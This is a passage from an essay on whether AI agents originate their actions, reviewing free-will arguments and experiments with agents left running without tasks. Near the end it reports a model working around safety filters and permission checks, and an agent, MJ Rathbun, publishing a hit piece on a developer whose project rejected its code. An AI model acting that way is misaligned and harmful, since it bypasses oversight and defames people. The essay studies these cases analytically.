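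A higher-level state, such as a desire, normally cannot change unless something physical changes too, so it seems to have no influence of its own. Ohmura and colleagues answer that a system can combine several higher-level functions in a sequence, and that the physical level does not fix the sequence. They also distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent-determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. A thermostat pursues one goal. The museum agent switches between tasks and generates some goals, at least as steps towards the operator's.

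Even if their model is correct, somebody could build or train a system that fits it. That person would then have supplied the laws by which the system's desires change, as evolution and upbringing supply them for people. The model gives "originates" a clear meaning, but one that would allow a system to originate an act even though a person started the system.

### Designed and manipulated people

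Philosophers test whether origins matter to responsibility by imagining people whose characters were deliberately designed. De Marco and Cyr review the best-known cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In one by Alfred Mele, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the past and the laws of nature, which in her deterministic universe allow only one future. She creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring about the event. Ernie later deliberates and performs the action. Many people judge that he is not responsible for it.

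Derk Pereboom uses a series of four cases, in each of which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons:

- Case 1: neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to kill her.
- Case 2: neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but do not intervene later.
- Case 3: Plum's home and community trained him to reason in this way.
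- Case 4: Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

In every case, Plum meets the main conditions for free action proposed by compatibilists, who hold that people can act freely in a deterministic world. He acts in character, wants to have the desire he acts on, responds to reasons and can apply moral reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, because factors beyond his control determine what he decides.

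The museum agent most resembles Ernie and Plum in Case 2, because people set it up and then leave it alone. But Diana knows and intends what Ernie will do, whereas the operator has never heard of the painting that the museum agent calls a forgery.

#### Replies that require ultimate origination

Pereboom accepts that his argument applies to everyone in a deterministic world. Kristin Mickelson considers whether Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself, rather than because of determinism. If that is right, free will is impossible, since nobody creates themselves in the required way.

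These views support a strong requirement of origination, but they don't support a contrast between the museum agent and a human curator, because the curator fails the requirement too. To keep the contrast, a critic would have to say that people have a power of origination that machines lack. Some philosophers believe that free agents have an internal source of indeterminism. The argument would then depend on this internal difference rather than on who switched the machine on.

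#### Replies that do not

Harry Frankfurt held that the freedom of a choice does not depend on the origin of the conditions that led to it, and that even a manipulated person can act freely. Similarly, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer calls the distant intentions of the people who bring Ernie into being irrelevant to his responsibility as an adult.

Michael McKenna works through Pereboom's cases in reverse. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 is responsible. If no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, that person should be just as open to Plum being responsible in Case 1. McKenna's supporters add that some new parents and religious converts report radical changes in themselves that they neither foresaw nor controlled.

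Other compatibilists agree that Ernie is not responsible but try to explain how he differs from ordinary people. *The Threat of Effective Intentions to Moral Responsibility in the Zygote Argument* argues that the difference is Diana's intention that Ernie would perform this very act. If that is the reason, the museum agent is like ordinary people in this respect, since nobody intended the forgery page. But De Marco and Cyr challenge this reply with a case in which an electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman's values while she sleeps, and the next day she decides to kill her neighbour and does so. Anyone who thinks she is not responsible must explain why without appealing to a manipulator.

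Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum in Case 1 does not even decide to kill Ms White. On his account, an exercise of agency must begin with an intention that arises within the agent, and the agent must guide the process until the intention is carried out. Plum meets the first condition because he intends to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists then guide the process to the result they want. This resembles the deviant causal chains that troubled Davidson, except that the chain passes through another person's plans.

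Buckareff contrasts the neuroscientists with a brain implant that replaces damaged tissue and helps Plum reach decisions. The implant is part of Plum and serves his aims, but a device programmed to enforce the neuroscientists' plan would undermine his agency just as they do. In an agent loop, a harness that copies the museum agent's notes back into its prompt is like the implant. A hidden filter that rewrote the agent's drafts to suit the operator would be like the enforcing device, and the published text would be the operator's doing. Ordinarily nobody steers the museum agent during the night, so Buckareff's argument gives no reason to deny that it acts. He leaves open what to say about people who were designed beforehand.

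These cases are mostly about freedom and responsibility. Pereboom builds all four so that Plum seems to act intentionally, since otherwise they would show nothing about intentional action. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still think the museum agent acts. On a stronger view, which Buckareff attributes to Helen Steward, acting means settling what will happen, so nobody acts if earlier events have already settled everything. If the museum agent's world were deterministic, then on this view neither the agent nor its operator would act.

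### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

The tracing premise predates electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by considering several things it might mean. One is that a machine can never do anything new. He asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught or follow from well-known general principles. Another is that a machine can never surprise people, and he replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people underrate this because they assume that anyone who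 knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

His question about teaching is a version of the regress objection and has the same limit. It gives a reason to doubt that people originate anything in a sense that machines cannot, but no evidence that machines originate anything. The point about surprise is a weaker defence of machines, because the drawing program's pictures surprise its programmer too.

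Later in the paper, Turing compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. Most minds, he suggested, are like the small pile and produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few respond to one idea with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same. The comparison suits an agent loop, in which a single instruction may lead to thousands of outputs, each helping to produce the next. A neutron from outside starts the disturbance in either pile, but what happens afterwards depends mainly on the pile.

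Lovelace's remark also assumes that whoever gives an order knows how to carry it out. That was true of a machine that followed a list of arithmetical steps, but when Alpöge asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody knew the steps.

### Descartes, Chomsky and stimuli

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* gives a more recent argument for the tracing premise. It begins with a test that René Descartes proposed in 1637. Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words when something acted on its body, but not one that arranged words in varied ways to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy added that human speech need not have a fixed connection with the speaker's condition or surroundings.

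In 1959 Noam Chomsky used a similar idea against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. A visitor looking at a painting might say "Dutch", "It's crooked" or "I'm hungry", and after each remark a follower of Skinner can name something that must have prompted it. Chomsky objected that this predicts nothing, because it identifies the stimulus only once the response is known. The stimulus becomes whatever the speaker had in mind, so it has been "driven back into the organism".

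The argument about AI has four steps:

1. What people say suits their situation, although no stimulus that one can identify independently determines it.
2. A language model produces an output when it receives an input and otherwise produces nothing, and one can identify the input without knowing the output.
3. An agent loop adds inputs such as tool results and sensor data, but its actions remain linked to inputs and serve human goals.
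4. Models are therefore "impelled" to act, with or without a loop, and never merely "inclined".

For the third step, the paper cites a catalogue of eighteen ways to design AI agents. In one design, the program uses several sources of data to anticipate the user's goals, and in another, several programs vote on what to do. The paper finds an identifiable human goal behind the agents' actions in all eighteen designs.

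The argument conflates what makes an output occur with what determines its content. We can know in advance that the heartbeat will wake the museum agent tonight. But the heartbeat text is the same every night, so it does not explain why tonight's output accuses a donor of owning a forgery. To explain that, an engineer would have to read the page and then search the emails and notes for whatever led to it. Chomsky criticised Skinner for using a similar method.

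A defender could reply that the engineer can record and replay the causes of the output, unlike those of a human conversation. But much of that record would be text that the museum agent wrote on earlier nights, so in that sense its stimuli, too, have moved inside the system.

### Randomness

According to the paper, giving a system a random starting point or letting chance affect its choices is not enough to break the link with inputs, even if it makes the system's behaviour unpredictable. The behaviour would also have to be intentional and suit the situation, and its suitability could not depend on people treating the machine as an extension of themselves.

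Two cases from the literature on free will support the view that randomness doesn't stop an outcome from being attributable to the person who started the process, or make it attributable to whoever carries the process out. Dretske repeats David Lewis's example of a bomb attached to a randomising device. If the bomb goes off and kills someone, whoever planted it is the killer, however small the chance was. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman whose values manipulators replace while she sleeps. Until the last moment, it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill the other or fall unconscious. She kills one of them. Anyone who thought the manipulation removed her responsibility is unlikely to change their mind because chance was involved.

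The absence of randomness does not rule out origination either. List argues that a system has free will, in a practical sense, if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions through its intentions. He says a deterministic program can have alternatives because we can describe it at different levels. Given a full record of the numbers inside the museum agent, only one next step might be possible, but the description "it has read the email and is trying to keep the records accurate" leaves open whether it will write to the donor or check the catalogue.

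The objection that this openness belongs to the vague description and not to the system would also apply to people if their brains were deterministic. List also limits his claim to systems that we can explain better by treating them as making choices than in any other way. A simple chess program does not qualify, because a rule that assigns one move to each position explains it just as well.

### Systems set loose

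*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* argues that people direct even the AI agents on Moltbook, a social network where a supporter of machine spontaneity might hope to see what agents do when let loose. A person has to register each agent and direct it to post on particular subjects, after which a heartbeat periodically encourages it to take part. The site opened in January 2026, and within days the agents had produced more than 120,000 posts, including discussions of forming a union and of a new religion called Crustafarianism. According to the paper, these posts succeed only in simulating human social media, which is the site's purpose.

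Moltbook is not good evidence of spontaneous behaviour, because a program that someone has told to post on a discussion site will post, and arguments about religion are common on such sites. Observing systems that nobody has given a task would be more informative.

However, the paper's standard may be impossible for any machine to meet. The paper says that a model's disproof of a mathematical conjecture would remain a mere function of its input even if the model understood that the disproof was correct. But every program needs some input or starting state to run. If an identifiable input is enough to show that a system is "impelled", then every experiment on a machine would find that the machine is impelled.

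### Spontaneous action as an engineering choice

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) takes the opposite view. She agrees that most publicly available language models never begin anything, but says this is only because engineers built them to answer requests. Developers are already removing this limit by placing models in systems that run continuously and monitor their surroundings, for example in financial markets and military networks.

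Sekatskaya also separates starting an action from responding to reasons. Animals had to look for food and avoid predators long before any of them could think in complex ways, so every animal that can plan can also start actions. Language models developed in a different order, and can weigh reasons at length in text but do nothing until someone calls them. She concludes that the connection between the two abilities is an accident of evolution. If so, a model's passivity is not evidence that it cannot act for reasons once it is running.

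List responds similarly to the objection that AI acts only when prompted. He compares a waiting system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. In his view, taking the initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

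A heartbeat timer lets a system start work without a human prompt, and it takes little engineering. Sekatskaya could count it as progress towards systems that begin their own work, while *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* counts it as one more stimulus. The trigger is not very important on either description. It would be strange to say that the museum agent became able to act when someone installed a timer, or that a person who started work only when an alarm clock rang did not act.

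Sekatskaya's view is less decisive about goals. She holds that a system has free agency only if it can change itself in line with its own higher-order goals, without its programmers directing the changes. She predicts that future systems will do this, but the museum agent is not yet an example, because its main goal stays as the operator wrote it.

### From one minute to one year

Suppose the operator gives the museum agent its standing instruction, starts the first session by hand and never touches the system again. Later, the page calling the painting a forgery appears. The table lists different intervals between the start and the page's appearance, assuming one heartbeat every half hour.

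| Time since the instruction | Heartbeats so far | What starts the session | What the model can draw on besides its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0 | The operator | The instruction and the existing website |
| One day | 48 | The timer | The same, with a day's emails and notes |
| One month | 1,440 | The timer | The same, with a month's notes and some working rules it has written for itself |
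| One year | 17,520 | The timer | The same, with a year's notes, many of them revisions of earlier ones |

The passage of time alone changes nothing. If the operator had written the page and scheduled it to appear a year later, it would be no less the operator's page. Similarly, the thirty years before Ernie's act don't make it any less a part of Diana's plan.

Within the first half hour, the timer permanently replaces the operator as the trigger. The main goal always comes from the same source, because the harness copies the same instruction into every prompt. The standing set-up, however, keeps changing. Suppose that in the third month a donor sends a false certificate, and the museum agent writes a rule in its memory file to treat gifts without purchase records as doubtful. In the twelfth month someone emails to ask about the painting. The museum agent finds no purchase record, follows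 its rule and publishes the accusation. The email is the triggering cause and the rule is a structuring cause, but the museum agent wrote that rule, whereas people had supplied all the structuring causes in the first minute.

A critic can trace the rule back to the model's training, the instruction and the false certificate. One can trace a person's habits back in the same way, but how the person acquired them still seems to matter. Mele describes a man called Chuck who deliberately trained himself to enjoy cruelty without reservation, and a kind woman called Sally who wakes up with Chuck's values because psychologists implanted them overnight. Each then kills someone. Many people hold Chuck responsible but not Sally, although they acted on similar values. A memory file the museum agent built up over a year of work is more like Chuck's character, and one an intruder substituted last night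 is more like Sally's. The likeness to Chuck is limited, because he set out to change himself, while the museum agent wrote its rule during a task.

The operator also becomes less able to foresee what the system will publish. After a minute, someone who knew the website could guess roughly what the agent would write, but after a year the content depends on thousands of emails that nobody could have predicted. Dretske thought that because the results of prompting other people are so sensitive to intervening coincidences, our agency does not extend to what they do. McCann replied that the results of our own actions can be just as sensitive and still be ours. A gambler who wins on a horse has still won, even though a loose stone on the track could have changed the result. So the coincidences alone do not show that the page is no longer the operator's.

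An engineer could test how much the year of running affected the accusation by restoring the files and rerunning that session several times, rewording the instruction in some runs, replacing the rule about purchase records in others, and emptying the memory file in the rest. If the accusation disappears only when the rule changes, its content depends more on what the museum agent wrote during the year than on how the operator worded the instruction. If it appears even with an empty memory file, the agent could have published the same page when it first started running.

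## What AI systems have done when left running

The museum agent always has a goal from its operator. Several researchers have instead given a model no goal and recorded what it does when a program keeps calling it. If a system has aims of its own, they might show up in these experiments, although the prompt, the harness and the model's training also shape the results.

### Eighteen runs without a task

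Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six models in an agent loop that never waited for a person. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a reflection and a plan, and the harness immediately called it again with both as input. The model's only tools let it store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations. The system prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want".

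Each model ran three times, for ten cycles a time. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Built projects | Studied its own workings | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
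| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one of the project runs, o3 worked on algorithms that find good routes by imitating the scent trails of ants. It proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, wrote out the algorithm, analysed a version with only two routes and drafted a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it worked through the code in text and listed four bugs.

Gemini tested whether it could predict its own actions. It wrote that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its stored notes instead. It recorded the failure and planned to predict kinds of action rather than particular ones. Opus began one run with the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, then applied the puzzle and several theories of consciousness to itself.

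Three of the six models followed a single pattern in all their runs. Szeider attributes this to their training, but the agreement between runs is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, between 0 and 0.2, so a model given the same prompt would tend to start similarly each time. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, because Grok ran at 0 and still showed all three patterns.

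### How far the runs were unprompted

Nobody told o3 to study ants, and Szeider calls this behaviour unprompted. But the system prompt described the model as "designed for continuous exploration", required it to choose what to explore, and explained that it existed in cycles with a memory that lasted between them. In 11 of the 18 runs, the model made itself the subject, and the prompt offered little else to write about.

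The models also had no way to stop. If a model had replied that there was nothing it wanted to do, the harness would have called it again with that reply. The models therefore stayed active for ten cycles because of the harness, and only what they did during those cycles is evidence about the models themselves. Even the long projects were partly a result of the harness, which prompted them for a plan at the end of every cycle.

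The operator's replies also steered some runs. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic, and the operator supplied examples and approved its definition. Opus dropped an analogy with mathematical logic after the operator challenged it. It also based its final theme, that limits give existence meaning, on the operator's remark about being mortal. The operator's replies influenced the o3 runs less, because o3 sent an average of 0.7 messages per run, while Sonnet sent 8.3.

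### Reading the files and doing nothing

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) describes a later experiment that used plainer prompts and gave the models something to look at besides themselves. The experiment placed ten models in folders of records from invented public services, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. The folders contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision. Only the model changed anything in a folder, so no output could be a reaction to a new event. The open-ended prompts included "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." A run lasted up to 50 turns, and the model could end it sooner.

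In 1,800 open-ended runs, the models nearly always read the records (96.9%) but seldom produced a document or set themselves a task (18.7%). In 80.3% of runs, the model wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time, often rereading the records. In 32.4%, it wrote that it needed an instruction. The models had no way to send a message, so some of this inaction may have been an attempt to ask for instructions. When the models were asked in the prompt for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

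Both experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's loop, it experimented on itself or theorised about its nature. In one of Kozachek and Srivastava's runs, where it was told to do what it wanted, it read each file once, wrote that its understanding was complete and ended the run on the ninth turn. The set-ups differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but the model evidently did not always introspect when it was free to choose what to do.

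Models again differed widely. The share of open-ended runs that produced anything ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, although more than half of Apertus's runs left only empty or generic files. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt, so each figure describes a model's behavior under a particular wording. In one scenario, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another with the same meaning.

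Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved differently from the rest. Kozachek and Srivastava also tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", which resembles the museum agent's standing instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the outstanding matters in 87% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 20%. It was also the only model whose files contradicted the records, which happened in 35% of its runs. The museum agent's page about the forged painting could be an error of this kind, without a hidden aim.

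### Two copies of a model in conversation

Developers have also tested models without a task by having two copies of a model talk to each other. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish recalls being struck that all the early conversations he ran seemed to follow a very similar course. Many conversations between the Claude models of 2025 ended in what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss attractor", a long exchange of celebratory affirmations and cosmic symbols.

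Anthropic repeated the test for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on the model and its tests. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, opening with variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The bliss pattern appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those from models of the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6's conversations most often ended with an exchange of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation.

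Whether the pattern has disappeared depends partly on how one measures it. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reached a spiritual or symbolic phase in the first half of its dialogues and stayed there, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. The study had a model judge which of six phases a dialogue had reached and counted the last two as bliss. Anthropic's description is narrower and mentions capital letters, infinity symbols and festive emoji.

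The circular endings also came from the set-up. Mythos Preview's copies said goodbye repeatedly because the harness kept passing each farewell to the other copy until the thirtieth turn. Anthropic's observation about the earlier turns is more useful. Some pairs began by inventing a small task, but the structure faded within a few turns, and the company reports "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". In Szeider's runs, o3 kept a project going for ten cycles with the help of stored notes and a required plan, neither of which these conversations had.

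### Weeks on a heartbeat

An AI system's existing set-up can supply a task even when nobody states one. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the system detected that its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The system received no task instruction and chose its work from built-in routines for inspecting and improving itself, under a policy that ruled out payments and publishing. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a loop in which the agent sets its own task after taking in a user's prompts and feedback, and says of such agents only that "it appears they are choosing their own goals".

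*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, ran six agents on OpenClaw's heartbeat for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. It tried to give them a reason to act by limiting their budgets. Every call to a model cost money, and an agent that ran out would stop for good. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another, called sami, compiled its essays into a book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5.

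How often the agents took the initiative depended heavily on what the researchers told them. Masumori and colleagues counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and at first there were few such messages. OpenClaw's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and included the line "You have no independent goals". In late April the researchers removed this and described the agent as artificial life "living in the real world". The number of spontaneous messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behaviour from the effect of the new description. Their measure may also count messages that are responses to the heartbeat or to something the agent has just read.

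The budget resembles the threat of deletion that an operator could impose on the museum agent. Under this budget, no agent earned enough to cover its costs, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure partly to websites blocking automated customers, and partly to the agents, which were much worse at finding problems that affected their own survival than at solving problems they were given.

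### Timing the posts on Moltbook

The seemingly spontaneous behaviour on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, was on a far larger scale, but some of it may have come from people. They could prompt their agents to post at any moment, and a security flaw let outsiders post under an agent's name. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. An agent that checks the site on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals unless a person steps in.

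Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Suppose that two accounts each post five times, leaving four intervals with a mean of 4 hours:

- Account A's intervals are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The standard deviation is √((0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4) ≈ 0.71 hours, so the coefficient is 0.71/4 ≈ 0.18.
- Account B's intervals are 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours. The standard deviation is √((9 + 9 + 4 + 64)/4) ≈ 4.64 hours, so the coefficient is 4.64/4 ≈ 1.16.

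Li classed regular accounts (scores below 0.5) as autonomous and irregular ones (scores above 1.0) as under human influence. Of 55,932 accounts active in the site's first fourteen days, 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough to be classified. Among these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% irregular and 29.9% in between.

Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted wide attention. The accounts that first mentioned consciousness, the Crustafarian religion and cryptocurrency were irregular, and the first account to post an anti-human manifesto was in the middle group. Li could not time the accounts that started the other two themes, claims of a secret language and talk of "my human". The site's own instructions to agents suggested talk of "my human". Li concludes that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account.

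This is weaker than it sounds because only four originators had a measurable pattern. If every classifiable account had been equally likely to start a theme, the chance that none of the four was regular would still be 0.847<sup>4</sup>, or about 51%. The search for origins was also crude, since it looked for the first use of certain keywords. For example, the post it identified as the first about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

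#### Whether uneven timing reveals a person

An agent that wakes at exactly regular intervals can still post unevenly, because it may not post every time it wakes. If it posts at a random half of its wakes, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.71, and if it posts at a random fifth, it is √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89. Both agents would fall outside Li's autonomous group even though no person had intervened.

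The site's shutdown could distort the figures further. Li says Moltbook was offline for 44 hours after the security flaw came to light. (The start and end times in his methods are about 68 hours apart, but elsewhere he dates the shutdown a day later, which would fit.) An account with twenty intervals of 4 hours and one of 44 has a mean interval of 5.9 hours, a standard deviation of 8.5 hours and a coefficient of variation of 1.44, so it would count as irregular only because the site was down. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second, but no correction for the shutdown. In periods of a few days after the restart, he found that 39% to 48% of active accounts were regular, far more than over the whole fortnight. Shorter periods make accounts look more regular anyway, but the higher share may also be partly because these periods don't include the shutdown.

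Li uses the shutdown as his main check on the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li takes this as confirmation that irregular accounts depend on people. The result suggests that their owners were paying attention, but it does not show that they wrote or requested the posts, since someone can reconnect an agent promptly and then leave it alone. Li also explains the later rise in regular accounts by saying that agents on a heartbeat needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the premise that every agent did. He warns that he worked under extreme time pressure and that errors may remain.

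Independent evidence did not support the timing method. Li scored posts for signs of human involvement, such as advertising and phrases that reported a completed task. These scores had almost no association with timing (Cramér's V = 0.04, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one; *P* = 0.20). Li concludes that the two signals capture different kinds of human influence, but it is equally possible that one or both fail to capture human influence.

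Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. A person sets the timer, and an owner can write a religion into an agent's personality file and let the agent post on schedule. Scripts can also post more regularly than any agent. Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in Li's early data, and when several of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to a single operator's automated campaign.

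At best, the method identifies what triggered a post, not where the post's goal came from. Li's study gives good reason to doubt claims that the viral posts were spontaneous, but it does not establish that people wrote them.

A later study of the site, Cha and Kim's *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It examined posts from April and May 2026 for claims about AI agents as a group, such as what "we agents" are owed or threatened by. Only 26 of the 227 authors in the main sample made a strong claim of this kind, and two of them made 44% of these claims. One AI model identified the strong claims, but a second model confirmed only 19 of the 50 it checked. Most of the apparent shared identity among agents came from a few accounts, and Cha and Kim cannot tell whether those accounts' prompts or training produced it, or whether all the accounts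 were machines.

### What task-free behaviour can show about agency

Task-free runs are good evidence of some of the capacities in Chai and Railton's profile. Nobody gave o3 the steps of its ant project, yet it formed sub-goals, kept to them over several cycles and looked for mistakes in its own work. Someone who thinks planning and self-monitoring are enough for a modest kind of agency can cite this run as evidence, whatever prompted it.

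The same run is poor evidence that o3 had a goal of its own, because the prompt told it to choose something to explore. That instruction doesn't explain why o3 preferred projects to philosophy, but training could, without any further goal, so Shkolnikov's identifiability problem applies here too. The contrast between Sonnet 4 and later Claude models suggests that a developer can change such preferences from one model to the next. A preference would count as a goal only if it guided the model's choices when circumstances changed. None of these studies blocked a model's chosen activity to see whether it would find another way to pursue it.

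Inactivity is just as hard to interpret. Models that did nothing with the public-service records usually did the work when asked, so they had the ability. Developers train models to wait for requests, and a new employee told "do what you want" on the first morning might also read the files and wait. Szeider reports that no model asked for more capabilities, which is informative because the models could write to the operator. Szeider also reports that no model tried to keep running after its session, but this is very weak evidence because the models had no tools for doing so.

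The models' statements about themselves are the least reliable evidence. Szeider asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human), then gave the same record to other models to continue as if it were their own and asked them the same question. Grok rated itself 1.0 on average when continuing its own records and 9.3 when continuing Sonnet's. The ratings depended on both the model answering and the text that came before, so a page of moving reflection in the museum agent's memory file would be no reason to think that the agent experienced anything.

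Systems with work to do are a better guide to the museum agent than systems without any. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored during internal use. According to Anthropic, the model did this to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. A system can therefore pursue the goal its operator set in ways the operator did not want.

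## Attribution: which thing people credit with an output, and why

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Matplotlib programming library, after the project rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator ran the agent on OpenClaw with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* adds that the operator had told the agent to schedule its own checks of GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

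No single trained model was responsible for everything MJ Rathbun did, although one model may have written the article. The museum agent could pose the same problem if its operator replaced its model one night with a rival company's. The table lists five things that could then be credited with the agent's outputs.

| Candidate | In the museum agent | After the change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The parameters, which thousands of other programs may also use | A different model |
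| Running instance | One session of calculation on particular computers | A different instance, as at every wake |
| Persona | The courteous assistant that donors write to | The same, if its manner and aims carry over |
| Model with its loop and memory | The whole installation | The same, with one part replaced |
| People and machine together | The installation and its operator | The same |

Which thing to credit with an output depends partly on the question. The model that computed a sentence may help to explain why the sentence calls a painting a forgery. But that model can't be what has been answering the donors' letters all year, because it did not last all year. *The Artificial Self* similarly argues that the boundary of an AI's identity can be coherently drawn around the instance, the model or the persona.

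### Whether a persona can outlast its model

In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers identifies what people talk to as a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such an entity to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though different computers around the world run it at different times.

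Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The standard is low enough that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, as Congdon (2025) observes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*.

Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion in a conversation with an AI is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his example of a conversation in which data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas compute successive replies. Only a written record connects them, and it does not make them one companion, just as a doctor who takes over a patient and reads the previous doctor's notes does not become the same person as that doctor.

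Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of the same model, unlike two doctors, have identical dispositions. This reply does not cover MJ Rathbun's case, because models from different companies are not copies of each other. They therefore also argue, against Birch, that the persona exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each predict what the other will do, so several models can sustain it in turn.

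Keeling and Street draw on Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every element. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a "glider" is a shape that seems to travel across the grid. Different cells make up the glider at different moments, but it is much easier to predict the grid by tracking the glider than by calculating every cell. They suggest that a persona's beliefs and desires are real in this sense if they are needed to predict a conversation efficiently. The volleyball Wilson in the film *Cast Away* fails this test because Chuck, the castaway, supplies both sides of their conversations.

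In Keeling and Street's own comparison with role-playing games, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. What the Queen wants predicts much of the game, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because two players explain the game more simply than two players and two characters. If a friend took over the part from Roberta, the Queen would continue but still have no mind. The argument therefore still has to establish that a persona explains the behaviour better than the models do, since surviving a change of model is not enough to make the persona the doer.

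An engineer could test this by giving several models MJ Rathbun's files, then giving the same models other files. If every model attacked its critics when given MJ Rathbun's files, and none did when given other files, the files would predict the attacks better than the choice of model. If only one company's model attacked anyone, and it did so whichever files it had, the attacks would be better attributed to that model.

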